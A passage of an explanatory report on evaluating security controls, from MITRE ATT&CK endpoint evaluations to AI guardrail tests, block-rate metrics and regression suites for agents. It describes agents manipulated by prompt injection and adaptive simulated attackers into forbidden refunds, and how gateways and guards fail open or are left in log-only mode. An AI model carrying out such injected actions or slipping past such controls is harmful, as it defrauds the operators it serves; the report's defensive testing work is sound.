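Testers can reduce the problem by varying the details. Atomic Red Team lets them replace default inputs such as the file name, and MITRE gave testers freedom in how they imitated APT3 because it wanted to test defences against behaviour, not a specific tool. The security company SCYTHE recommends making small changes to an emulation plan between runs. Its *Adaptive Adversary Emulation (Part 1)* argues that each plan is only a snapshot of a threat that keeps changing. If a product stops the original script but not a slightly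 altered one, its rule is too narrow.

The objection is much weaker when a control fails the test. A product that can't stop a script its makers have had years to study is unlikely to do better against an unfamiliar version of the same attack. Often the failure has a simpler cause, such as a disabled product or a rule that no longer works after an update. GitLab's *Atomic Testing* compares its tests to the unit tests programmers use to check that software still behaves as expected, because changes in the underlying technology can break detection rules.

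A scripted test can therefore expose a control that someone has switched off, even if it can't show how the control would handle a new attack. If the tester also checks the file, the test can expose a control in log-only mode too.

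## Public evaluations of endpoint products and agent guardrails

Several organisations run the same attacks against many vendors' products and publish the results, which an operator can check before buying a control. The best-known evaluations cover endpoint products, which protect computers such as laptops and servers, including any that run agents. Independent tests of products that guard AI systems are much newer.

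### How MITRE separates detection from protection

In the ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's staff emulate a known group's attack on a test network where the vendor has installed its product. They test detection and protection separately.

Products don't block anything during the detection test. The attack runs without interruption to measure how much each product detects, according to *Achieving 100% Protections in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Round 7*, a brochure from AhnLab, a South Korean participant. MITRE grades the evidence for each small action in the attack, called a sub-step. The lowest grade, None, means the product didn't flag the action as suspicious. General means it did, Tactic means the alert also identified the attacker's goal, and Technique means it identified the method as well.

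Every sub-step goes through, whatever detection grade the product receives for it, so even a product with a perfect detection score has only recorded the actions, as an AWS gateway does in log-only mode.

ESET, another security company that took part, says vendors switch on all their protective features for the protection test. MITRE records each tested activity as either "Protected" or "Not Blocked", so an activity that only triggers an alert is recorded as "Not Blocked".

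The protection test also uses shorter attacks, so that an early block doesn't leave later defences untested. In the 2024 round, MITRE ran separate micro plans, as Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* explains. For these plans, MITRE assumed that the attacker was already inside the network.

### The 2025 enterprise round

MITRE (2025) released the results of its latest published enterprise round on December 10, 2025. Eleven vendors took part, including CrowdStrike, Sophos and Trend Micro. One scenario imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that deceives employees to get into a company's systems and then exploits its cloud services. The other imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored group that spies on its targets over long periods. The round was MITRE's first to include attacks on cloud infrastructure, and MITRE put more weight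 on protection than in earlier rounds.

There were seven protection tests, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*:

1. theft of login credentials;
2. manipulation of an identity provider, a service that handles logins for other systems;
3. movement from a device without security software to one that has it;
4. malware that gives the attacker a first foothold;
5. malware followed by movement through the network;
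6. harmless activity that the product should leave alone;
7. compromise of an AWS cloud account.

By ESET's count, nine of the eleven vendors entered this part of the evaluation. ESET finds it peculiar that only about two-thirds of participants usually enter it. A vendor that enters only the detection test provides no evidence from MITRE that its product blocks attacks.

The test of harmless activity serves the same purpose as the $450 refund in an operator's own test. Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked some harmless activity, so each had at least one false positive. False positives had also been a problem in the previous round. William Booth, who manages the evaluations, said in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* that some vendors' false-positive rates were higher than their detection rates.

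MITRE dropped the second test, in which an attacker changed which login services trusted each other. Forrester says MITRE did so because malicious changes are hard to tell from an administrator's legitimate ones.

The same difficulty affects agents, because a customer-service agent makes a fraudulent refund with the same tool and credentials as a proper one. An endpoint product on the agent's computer might detect nothing unusual in either refund, because only the company's refund policy distinguishes them. A good result in all the other protection tests is therefore weak evidence that the product would stop an $800 refund.

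### Why an early block is worth more

A product can stop an attack and still leave the attacker with something useful. Suppose an attacker plans to steal an employee's password, use it to open the customer database and copy the records. One product blocks the program that steals the password, while another blocks the copying. Both keep the records inside the company, but the second leaves the attacker with the password, which they can try from a computer the product doesn't cover.

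Forrester says the 2025 protection tests were meant to measure this difference by checking whether a product stopped attackers before they stole credentials or gained lasting access. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* describes a similar approach in the previous round, which recorded whether a product blocked the behaviour and how far the attack had got.

A summary score may not show how early a product blocked an attack. Palo Alto Networks' *Exploring Protection Tests in MITRE Round 4* reports that seven vendors in that earlier round claimed 100% protection because their products had made at least one correct block in every test they entered. Some of those blocks came later in the attack than others. Palo Alto Networks sells a competing product and had a reason to look for differences, but the point about timing is still valid. An operator needs to know the sub-step at which the block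 occurred, and MITRE publishes results at that level.

AhnLab's brochure describes two early blocks from 2025. The attacker downloaded a program to a networked computer in one test and a script in another, and AhnLab's product stopped both files before they could do what the attacker wanted. It identified each by a malicious signature, so these examples don't show how it would treat a tool it had no signature for. A test with the EICAR file has the same limitation.

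### Where the 100% claims come from

MITRE doesn't rank the vendors or say which results matter most. Vendors choose which results to emphasize in their own marketing, and several reported a 100% result.

Sophos announced that it had detected all 90 sub-steps of the attack and earned the top grade for 86 of them. According to a footnote, these results came from the "Configuration Change" run. ESET explains that participants could adjust their products after the first run. In the 2024 round, according to Palo Alto Networks, vendors could use an optional fourth day to repeat steps and try to improve their detection results.

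A vendor has already faced the attack once before the second run, so a good result there shows that its staff can tune the product to recognise a known attack. That is useful to a customer that employs people to do such tuning, but it doesn't show what the product would have detected the first time. The 90 sub-steps were part of the detection test, so Sophos's product didn't block any of them there.

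Trend Micro's *Trend Vision One™ Stacks Up Against Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda* also lists its results, 100% coverage and 100% protection, under "after configuration change". WatchGuard reports "100% prevention" when discussing only one of the two scenarios, the one modelled on Mustang Panda. Cybereason claims 100% accuracy in its headline, although its product was one of the three that blocked harmless activity. The company may be counting only its detections.

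ESET also claims 100% protection, and it scored 66.67% for detection, which was tested separately. ESET argues that detecting every minor sub-step would overwhelm analysts with alerts without improving the defence. ESET has an interest in making this argument, but an operator who only wants to know what a product blocks can disregard the detection score.

VectorCertain, which has a rival product, calculated a much lower number from the same protection results in its press release *The World's Best Cybersecurity Vendors Blocked 31% of Attacks* (2026). It seems to have divided the number of sub-steps a product blocked by the total number of sub-steps in the tests. For example, it reports that the best products in the cloud test blocked one of thirteen sub-steps, or 7.7%.

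This method penalises early blocks. A product that stops an attack at the first of thirteen sub-steps scores 7.7%, because the attacker never reaches the other twelve. Blocking only the last sub-step earns the same score. VectorCertain also reports that all nine vendors blocked 0% in the identity test, but MITRE had dropped that test.

VectorCertain also says that five of the nine products blocked nothing in the cloud test before any configuration changes. If that is right, a customer who installed one of those five with its initial settings would have had no protection from that attack, however well the product did after tuning.

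VectorCertain contrasts the 31% with a 100% block rate for its own product, which checks AI agents' actions before they run. It acknowledges that the 100% figure comes from its own tests and is not a MITRE result, so the two percentages in its headline aren't comparable.

Forrester analyst Allie Mellen warned buyers after the 2024 round not to trust vendors' claims of 100%. In remarks reprinted in SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations*, she said such vendors were probably showing only favourable parts of the results, using settings too strict for a real company, or treating the evaluation as a competition.

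Test conditions can also make a product look worse than it is. Symantec said its product normally learns which behaviours are usual at a company and blocks the unusual ones. Laboratories often skip this learning period, and Symantec said that in an earlier MITRE round the product therefore logged behaviours it would have blocked for a real customer. This is the vendor's own explanation, but an operator can check it by asking how long the product needs before it starts to block.

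### The state of public testing in 2026

MITRE does not appear to have published results from a 2026 enterprise round by early December 2026. The 2025 results came out on December 10, so new ones may be close. MITRE was already preparing the 2026 round during the 2025 one, and VectorCertain says it has enrolled in the 2026 round. Field Effect (2026), which monitors other companies' security, also announced that it would take part in MITRE's evaluations this year.

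However, the programme has shrunk from 30 participants in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Poireault (2026) in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said the team tries to make the test harder every year and sometimes misjudges the balance.

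The withdrawals make scores difficult to compare across years. Techzine, a European technology site, reports that two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack in 2024. It puts the 2025 average at almost 100% and notes that the weaker participants had left. A buyer who saw only the averages might greatly overestimate how much the products had improved.

Some vendors have joined a new British test instead. SE Labs, a testing company in London, began attacking products in July 2026 for its PIVOT programme and expects to publish results in January 2027. Participants include CrowdStrike, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, and analysts from Gartner and Forrester will see the evidence before publication. SE Labs follows each attack from beginning to end and promises to distinguish between products that identified the attack, products that interrupted it before significant harm, and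 products that detected it but let the attacker go further. If it reports those categories separately, buyers won't have to work out from sub-steps whether a product that detected an attack also blocked it.

Other laboratories give a simple pass-or-fail verdict. Eleven of 14 endpoint products passed a September 2026 test, according to AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026).

### SecureIQLab's plan for testing AI security products

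Testers of AI guardrails face the same questions about blocking, settings and false positives. SecureIQLab, a testing company, set out its answers in March 2026 in *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0*. The methodology covers products that sit between an application and a language model and inspect what passes in each direction.

It has 24 attack scenarios. Eight concern the model's input, such as instructions hidden in a document. Thirteen concern its output, such as another user's data or a harmful database command. The last three concern the documents that an application retrieves to help the model answer. The test data includes canary values for detecting leaks.

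Another eight scenarios test for false positives. For example, a product shouldn't block security training material just because it mentions prompt injection, or mistake an order number for a password. The second error would matter for the refund agent, because nearly every legitimate refund request includes an order number.

The plan awards points for blocking and for logging each attack. The table applies these scores to two imaginary products, each facing 100 equally weighted attacks.

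| What the product does with the attack | Score for each attack | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and logs it | 100% | 50 attacks | 40 attacks |
| Blocks it without a useful log | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Logs it but lets it through | 25% | 0 | 40 attacks |
| Neither blocks nor logs it | 0% | 50 attacks | 20 attacks |
| **Overall score** | | **50%** | **50%** |

Both products score 50%, but 50 attacks get past Product A and 60 get past Product B. A product that logged every attack and blocked none would still score 25%. SecureIQLab has a reason to give credit for logging, since a company can investigate an attack it has a record of. But an operator who wants to know whether a product blocks attacks needs the four counts and can't recover them from the overall score. SecureIQLab also weights its scores by risk, which makes the counts even harder to work out.

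The four outcomes leave out model refusals, which AMTSO's draft counts separately. The plan's "baseline configuration" step means installing each product with the settings its vendor recommends, which is different from AMTSO's baseline run. The plan's description of the testing doesn't call for running the attacks without the product, so it isn't clear how the testers would tell a block from a refusal when the product leaves no useful log.

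Testing with the vendor's recommended settings is sensible because many customers keep them, but it can also put a product in the 25% row even though it is able to block. For example, Cisco's DefenseClaw, which isn't on SecureIQLab's list, is in a log-only mode when an operator first turns on its guardrail. The plan calls for enabling all relevant protections, but the laboratory would have to decide whether that includes switching such a product to its blocking mode.

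The plan covers tool calls only briefly. Scenario 17, "Excessive Agency", checks whether a product prevents unsafe tool use after an attacker has manipulated the model's output. The plan excludes standalone firewalls for agents and for the Model Context Protocol, which are the products most likely to enforce a rule such as a $500 refund limit.

SecureIQLab planned to publish individual reports and a comparison on July 20, 2026, and AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists the same date. As of early December, no comparative results appear to be public. The comparison would be valuable because the 18 products under consideration included ones from Google, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and F5.

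### Self-funded and commissioned tests

SecureIQLab pays for this programme itself and promises in *Independent validation. The layer your stack is missing* that vendors have no influence on its methods or results. Vendors can't withdraw just because they expect a poor score. If SecureIQLab excuses a vendor after testing, for instance because the product turns out to be outside the plan's scope, the vendor would appear as "Tested, not published".

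Vendors can buy the rights to use their results from the programme in marketing, and they are more likely to do so after a good score. SecureIQLab also awards badges in four ranks, from "Leader" to "Upcomer", which vendors show in their advertising, according to its *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap*. Good results will therefore probably reach buyers more often than bad ones, though these arrangements don't show that any score is wrong.

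F5, which sells application security products, commissioned a separate test from the same laboratory. F5 (2026) reported in March that its AI Guardrails product had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36%, across ten categories. The block rate was 99.33% for prompt injection and 98.68% for excessive agency, which F5 describes as including unauthorised access to tools. On its page about the test, F5 says it "engaged" SecureIQLab but had no part in designing or running the test.

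F5's independence from the testing is reassuring about how SecureIQLab counted the blocks, but not about the choice of what to test or report. The self-funded plan includes one false-positive scenario for every three attacks, but F5 gives no false-positive rate for the commissioned test. A guardrail that rejected every message would have blocked all 19,679 attacks. F5's product surely handles ordinary messages better than that, but the 98.36% block rate doesn't measure how much better.

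A second SecureIQLab test of F5's products suggests how much a block rate depends on the attacks used. It combined AI Guardrails with F5's web application protection and used about 2,000 attacks and harmless requests. The products blocked 95% of prompt injections, so 5% got through, about seven times the 0.67% in the larger test. The two tests may have defined prompt injection differently, and the smaller one may have included too few cases for a precise figure.

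In the second test, SecureIQLab also measured the defences with and without the guardrail, a comparison missing from the 98.36% result. F5's web protection alone was 19% effective against attacks on language models, and adding AI Guardrails raised this to 97%. The increase is better evidence of the guardrail's own effect.

F5 had complained a few days earlier, in *Setting the standard* (2026), that the industry has no broadly accepted, rigorous standards for testing whether AI security controls work.

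### NSS Labs tests what each product claims to do

On the day F5 announced its results, NSS Labs (2026), another testing company, said that nobody had yet tested AI guardrails independently. It was starting its own testing programme, with the test equipment maker Keysight as lead partner. A month later, NSS Labs (2026) released its methodology and asked companies for comments by May 15.

The NSS Labs methodology has eight parts. Some, such as resistance to prompt injection, prevention of data theft and the quality of the product's records, resemble parts of SecureIQLab's. One part covers agents and their tool calls, so the programme may be more useful to an agent's operator. NSS Labs plans to run hundreds of thousands of variations on its attacks and won't show vendors all the test cases in advance. This will make it harder for vendors to write rules that recognise the test, as they did with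 Spycar.

NSS Labs doesn't expect any product to do everything, so it tests each one on the features its vendor documents publicly. A prompt filter therefore doesn't fail for ignoring tool calls if its vendor never claimed that it checks them. But two products with equally good results may have passed different tests. A product that checks only prompts could do as well as one that also checks tool calls, yet only the second might stop an agent from issuing a refund through a tool call. NSS Labs says its reports will highlight which capabilities each product supports, and an operator would need to read that part before any score.

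According to the NSS Labs summary, the methodology also measures how accurate policies and filters are and how the product affects performance. No results for individual products appear to be public yet.

### Applying a result to a different agent

A test result describes one version of a product, with particular settings, in front of a particular application, but it can still be useful to an operator with a different agent. If a product failed to stop simple prompt injections at its vendor's recommended settings, the operator has good reason to look elsewhere or ask what has changed. If several products faced the same attacks under the same conditions, their results can help the operator decide which to try first.

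A high score is harder to apply to another deployment, and the first thing to check is whether its settings match those tested. According to Red Hat, which works with the product, F5's AI Guardrails can block an interaction, mask sensitive data in it, or let it through and flag it for review. An operator who chose the last option, called audit mode, would block none of the attacks counted in the 98.36% score.

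The operator's tools may also differ from the laboratory's. A product that scored 98.68% for excessive agency might stop a different share of forbidden refunds, because the laboratory's attacks didn't necessarily involve refunds and the product can't enforce a $500 limit unless someone gives it the rule. With that rule, an exact comparison of amounts might stop every over-limit refund that passes through it.

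The overall percentage also depends on how many attacks of each kind the laboratory chooses to include. F5's ten categories range from biased language to attempts to copy a model, but a refund agent might face few of these and many customers who exaggerate their complaints. The result for the category closest to the agent's work is then a better guide than the overall percentage, which would mostly reflect attacks that the operator rarely sees.

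A public result can't replace a test of the operator's own installation, but it can improve that test. The operator can adapt the scenarios in which the product did worst to its own tools and run them with a baseline. It should also include some of its own legitimate requests, such as the $600 refunds for damaged furniture, because no laboratory will have tested those.

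## What coverage and block-rate figures measure

Tests like these produce hundreds of results, which operators and vendors usually summarise as percentages. Four percentages are especially useful, and because their denominators differ, a control can score well on one and badly on another.

| Figure | Count | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Test coverage | Techniques tested | Techniques in scope |
| Enforcement coverage | Tools or paths that pass an enforcement point | All tools or paths |
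| Block rate | Attempts prevented | Valid attempts |
| False-positive rate | Legitimate actions that the control flags or blocks | All legitimate actions tested |

An attempt is valid if the agent really made the forbidden call and a baseline run showed that the call would otherwise have succeeded.

### Two controls for the same refunds

Suppose a shop's agent can give customers money through ten routes, including card refunds, store credit and replacement gift cards. The operator has listed 25 attack techniques and is comparing two controls. The first is a guardrail at the gateway, where a language model reads each tool call on six of the ten routes, along with the surrounding conversation. The second is a check inside the payment system that compares each amount with the $500 limit on all ten routes.

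| | Gateway guardrail | Payment check |
|---|---|---|
| Test coverage | 24 of 25 (96%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Enforcement coverage | 6 of 10 (60%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Block rate | 198 of 200 (99%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| False-positive rate | 12 of 100 (12%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |

An operator who compared only the block rates would choose the guardrail, but its 99% applies only to the six routes it checks. If attackers used all ten routes equally often, the guardrail would stop about 59% of their attempts (99% of six tenths) and the payment check would stop 80%. Attackers who found the four unchecked routes would use only those, and the guardrail would stop none of their attempts.

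The payment check's 80% block rate depends on which attempts the tester chose. The check blocked all 160 attempts to pay out more than $500 at once, but missed all 40 in which the agent split a large refund into small ones. If 100 of the 200 attempts had been split refunds, the same check would have blocked only 50%.

Test coverage is the share of techniques that the operator tested, whether or not the control blocked them. If the guardrail had failed every test, its coverage would still be 96%. But low coverage limits what the other results show, because nobody knows how the payment check handles the 15 techniques that the operator didn't try.

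Enforcement coverage gives every path equal weight, so the figure can be high despite a serious gap. A gateway in front of 19 of an agent's 20 tools covers 95% of them. If the remaining tool runs shell commands, the agent may be able to use it to do whatever the gateway forbids. The denominator also leaves out any path that nobody has listed, so it can be too small. The proof by Sankar and colleagues holds only if enforcement coverage is 100%.

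### Refusals and retries

Suppose a tester sends an agent 500 hostile requests. The model refuses 300 and makes a forbidden call for each of the other 200. The gateway stops 150 of those calls, so its block rate is 75%. A tester who counted refusals as blocks would report 90%, because only 50 of the 500 requests led to harm.

Then the company switches to a model that refuses only 100 of the same requests. The gateway still blocks 75% of the forbidden calls, but it now receives 400 of them, so forbidden refunds double from 50 to 100. The 90% figure measured the gateway and the previous model together, so the operator can't apply it to the new model.

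Retries can make a block rate misleading. If an agent requests the same $800 refund ten times in one conversation and the gateway stops the first nine, the gateway has blocked 90% of the attempts, but the customer has the $800. Measured by conversation, the block rate is 0%. An operator therefore needs to know whether a published rate counts calls, conversations or attacks.

### How endpoint products cover ATT&CK

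Security companies have advertised their coverage of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue for years. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this coverage is a good measure of security. It studied the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as of October 2022. Vendors label each rule with the ATT&CK techniques it should detect. A product's coverage was the share of the 191 techniques then in the catalogue that appeared as a label on at least one of its rules.

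Carbon Black covered 55% of the techniques, Splunk 52% and Elastic 48%. Some of that coverage came from rules the vendors rated low or medium risk, which analysts are less likely to look at first. With only the high-risk rules, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black had no risk scores, but its high-severity rules alone covered 46%.

Coverage figures count a technique once, however many rules a product has for it. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, while about one technique in ten had a single rule in each product. Attackers can carry out most techniques in many ways, and a single rule may detect only one of those ways. An agent's test coverage has the same weakness, because a tester who tries one split refund can mark the whole technique as tested.

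Fifty-three of the techniques (28%) had no rule in any of the three products. Virkud and colleagues read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques and found a likely reason for all but two. The known detection methods for 21 of them don't work well, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Another 13 involve systems other than the computers an endpoint product protects, and eight happen on outside platforms, such as when an attacker reads a company's social media. A vendor that wanted 100% coverage would have to add rules that work badly or can't work at all, so a lower figure may reflect good judgement.

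The three products tended to concentrate on the same techniques, and together they covered 72% of the catalogue. Their technique labels for the same threat were much less consistent. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular malware or criminal groups, named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of these, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels matched fully for only one threat. For the criminal group FIN7, the three products used 14 different labels and shared none.

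Part of this disagreement is expected, since a criminal group does many things and each product may detect different ones. But the labels also differed when the rules were nearly identical. Elastic and Splunk had rules for suspicious use of the same Windows network tool that differed by only one command option. Elastic labelled the activity as remote control of the computer, while Splunk labelled it as data theft. A coverage chart could therefore show each product as missing something it detects.

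A MITRE employee told Virkud and colleagues that such variety in labels may not be a problem and could even be good. That is reasonable when analysts use the labels to understand an alert, because more than one description can be correct, but the variety is a problem when buyers add the labels up. A cyber risk assessment company told the researchers that its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

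The study's data is four years old. The products have surely changed since then, and the number of techniques used to calculate coverage has grown. A product that covered 105 techniques scored 55% in 2022. With the same rules, it would score about 46% against the 227 techniques in the October 2026 version. These percentages count only detection rules, so they don't measure what a product blocks.

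### One agent guard, measured several ways

*TACT-Bench* provides figures for a similar comparison of an agent control. Its Tool-Guard checks each call that would change something against the shop's database, using fixed rules written from the shop's policy. Every tool that can make such a change has a guard, so enforcement coverage is 100% for those tools.

Before the experiments, the benchmark's developers replayed the correct tool calls for all its tasks to check that Tool-Guard wouldn't block them. Of the 116 calls, 27 reached a guard, which blocked none of them. The other 89 only read information, so they needed no check. The false-positive rate in this replay is 0 out of 27, and reporting it as 0 out of 116 would make the test look about four times as large as it was.

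The developers also sent 23 forbidden calls, and Tool-Guard blocked 21 of them (91%). They had expected the two misses, because Tool-Guard doesn't read the conversation and both violations depend on something the customer said. In one, the agent sends a password reset link to the email address on file, although the customer has said she can no longer access it. In the other, a refund matches an approval in the database, and only the conversation shows that the customer isn't entitled to it. The test program lists both calls as expected to get through, so a successful run means that Tool-Guard blocked the other 21 and still has these two gaps.

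Tool-Guard did less well in full conversations with a simulated attacker. Across six models, a forbidden call or unauthorised change took place in 17.3% of attack conversations without a guard and in 8.4% with Tool-Guard. Tool-Guard only roughly halved that rate, although it covered every relevant tool and stopped 91% of the test calls. The two blind spots correspond to two of the benchmark's 17 attack scenarios, or about 12% of the conversations, so they could account for all the remaining harmful actions.

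The benchmark's headline failure rate fell by a smaller proportion, from 39.3% to 30.9%. That rate also counts conversations in which the agent did nothing forbidden but failed to complete a legitimate request. A guard can't fix those failures, which made up more than half of all failures even when no guard was used.

Policy-Guard, the benchmark's other guard, uses a language model that does read the conversation. It blocked 32.2% of the calls it checked, compared with 7.1% for Tool-Guard. Most of those calls came from conversations with honest customers, so neither percentage is a block rate in the sense used here. With Policy-Guard in place, harmful actions still occurred in 6.6% of attack conversations, only slightly fewer than with Tool-Guard.

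Policy-Guard's false-positive rate depends on what counts as an error. It is 24.7% of honest conversations if every block counts, and 8.1% if only authorised calls that the guard never approved count. The guard failed open on 22 calls because of errors in the check. The benchmark includes these in the 1,321 calls that passed, so they nominally count towards enforcement coverage although no check evaluated them.

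### No failures in n runs

If a gateway stops all 300 forbidden refunds sent to it in a test, the observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. A gateway that lets through one forbidden refund in 1,000 would still stop all 300 in about three out of four such tests.

The standard calculation asks how high the true failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

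(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Medical researchers have long used the rule for side effects that weren't observed in a trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) calls a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand the seminal discussion of why zero events don't imply zero risk. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for reviewing medical evidence, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects in a trial. A baseline run provides that check in a test of an agent control.

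*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, uses the same arithmetic to set the size of its experiments. Its plan calls for a few hundred runs for each combination of conditions to support a claim that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1% of runs. Pooling the runs from several conditions wouldn't support the claim for each one.

The bound is too low if n includes requests in which the model attempted no change. Hossain and Mahmud's software saved no protected changes in 167 requests, which gives a bound of 3/167, or 1.8%. But the models attempted a change in only 65 of those requests, so the bound should be 3/65, or 4.6%. Even that is optimistic, because the requests repeated the same few wordings.

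When a control applies a fixed rule, the operator learns more by reading the rule or by changing the amount, the tool and the type of refund than by repeating the same request. A gateway that compares 800 with 500 gets the same result every time, so 300 identical requests amount to little more than one test. Repeated runs are more informative for a guardrail that uses a language model, because its verdict on the same request can vary.

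### From one attempt to many

A failure rate of 1% sounds low, but an agent may try a forbidden action many times. If each attempt gets through with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 10% over ten attempts and 63% over 100. The table shows this chance for 100 forbidden attempts in real use, based on the highest failure rate consistent with a test that had no failures.

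| Clean test runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

These are worst cases that the test can't rule out, and a gateway that passed 30 tests may well be perfect. But to show with 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in k attempts is below 5%, an operator needs about 58 clean runs for every expected attempt, or roughly 5,800 runs for 100 attempts. Few teams will run that many tests with a real agent, which is a good reason to prefer controls whose rules people can also check by reading them.

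### When attempts aren't independent

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, which is false when failures share a cause. Suppose someone leaves the gateway in log-only mode on one day in 100, and it blocks every attempt on the other days. Averaged over the year, 1% of attempts get through, but all of them do so on the same few days. If a tester made 300 attempts in one afternoon and the gateway blocked them all, that would be good evidence that it was working that afternoon, but very little evidence about the rest of the year.

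Shared causes of failure matter most for attacks that need several steps. If an attack required two forbidden calls and each had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the attack would succeed once in 10,000 tries. With the gateway that stops working on one day in 100, the same attack carried out within a day succeeds once in 100 tries, because both calls get through on the same day.

Similar test cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. The basic set in *TACT-Bench* has 153 attack conversations for each model, made up of nine versions of each of 17 scenarios. *TACT-Bench* reports a margin of error on a model's failure rate of 7 to 8 percentage points when the conversations are treated as independent, and about 18 points after allowing for the similarities within each scenario. By that measure, the 153 conversations provide about as much evidence as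 20 to 30 independent ones.

An attacker who adapts causes a more serious problem, because each failed attempt can make the next more likely to succeed. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each block to double the next attempt's chance. After seven attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 82%. The formula for independent attempts, with p at 1%, gives 7%.

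In *TACT-Bench*, simulated attackers who relied on a single kind of persuasive argument made the agents fail in 21.0% of conversations on average. The rate was 39.3% for the benchmark's own attackers, who chose their next tactic after reading each reply. Adaptation may not explain the whole difference, because these attackers were also given stories written for each scenario. But it did help them in some conversations. In one, the agent explained the shop's procedure for damaged furniture, and the attacker used that explanation in the next message to get a replacement sofa without the required inspection.

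*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a record without failures can show about repeated attempts at a multi-step task. Its bounds allow the agent to adapt, provided that after every possible history of earlier attempts, the next attempt at a step is no more likely to succeed than it was in testing. It isn't enough for this to hold on average across histories, and the method assumes the condition without testing it. An attacker who learns from each block can easily violate it.

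Even when the condition holds, the result depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failed attempt. In one of their examples, testers try each of four steps ten times, and every attempt fails. The operator wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of anyone completing all four steps is at most 1%. The 40 failed attempts support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but for only ten if the attacker keeps every completed step.

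This gives operators a reason to check what an attacker still has after a block. A gateway that denies one call and lets the conversation continue may leave the attacker with a verified identity or an open return. Ending the session would remove that progress, but not what the attacker has learned. It would also interrupt honest customers whose calls the gateway blocked by mistake.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite assessment can rule out an attacker who waits to interfere with the system until the operator has approved it.

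## Regression suites for agent guardrails

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that a team reruns after each change to find protections that have stopped working. An operator's approval can go out of date even if no attacker is waiting for that to happen.

### Why a block can lapse

Suppose the refund gateway stopped an $800 refund in March. By April, someone may have switched the rule to log-only mode or raised a guardrail's threshold so that it flags less. A sandbox software update may have added a defect like the one in Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime. Or the payments team may have changed the refund tool to take amounts in dollars instead of cents. The rule's limit of 50,000 would then mean $50,000 instead of $500, and the $800 refund would go through even though nobody had changed the rule.

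Other changes come from outside the company. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a method for regression testing agents, gives an illustrative example of a support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right place on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, after the model's provider has updated the model without notice. The company learns of the drop from customers' complaints. The example concerns accuracy, but a new model can also affect a control, for instance by trying a route to the payment system that the old model never used.

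Tools that another company maintains can change in the same way. An agent reads a description of each tool to decide when and how to use it. Microsoft warns that in some configurations a new description takes effect without another approval. The description can redirect an agent as effectively as the operator's instructions can, so Microsoft advises reviewing changes to both with equal care.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen test suite and comparing the results with earlier baselines whenever the model, the prompts or the search method changes, or after a major update to the documents the system uses. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, adds changes to the agent's memory policy and to the software around its tools as reasons to rerun the tests. An operator testing a control would also rerun them after changes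 to the control's rules or thresholds, or to the sandbox.

A regression suite that runs only when the operator's developers change their code will miss updates that a model provider or tool supplier makes without notice. Also running the suite on a schedule partly solves this, and the Cloud Security Alliance considers scheduled runs feasible with ordinary tools.

### How a RAMPART test works

Microsoft released RAMPART, a free framework for such suites, on May 20, 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* presents it as a way to turn attacks, incidents and legitimate tasks into tests that developers rerun while they build an agent. RAMPART extends PyRIT, Microsoft's older tool for attacking AI models, and its tests run in pytest, a common program for testing Python code. In late November, version 0.1.0 was still the only release on the *RAMPART* download page.

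A team starts by writing an adapter, a short piece of code that connects the team's agent to the framework. For each run, the adapter opens a new session, sends the agent the test's request, and reports the agent's answer along with any tool calls and side effects it can observe. According to Microsoft's *Authoring Tests*, the adapter also declares whether it can observe text alone, text and tool calls, or text, tool calls, and side effects.

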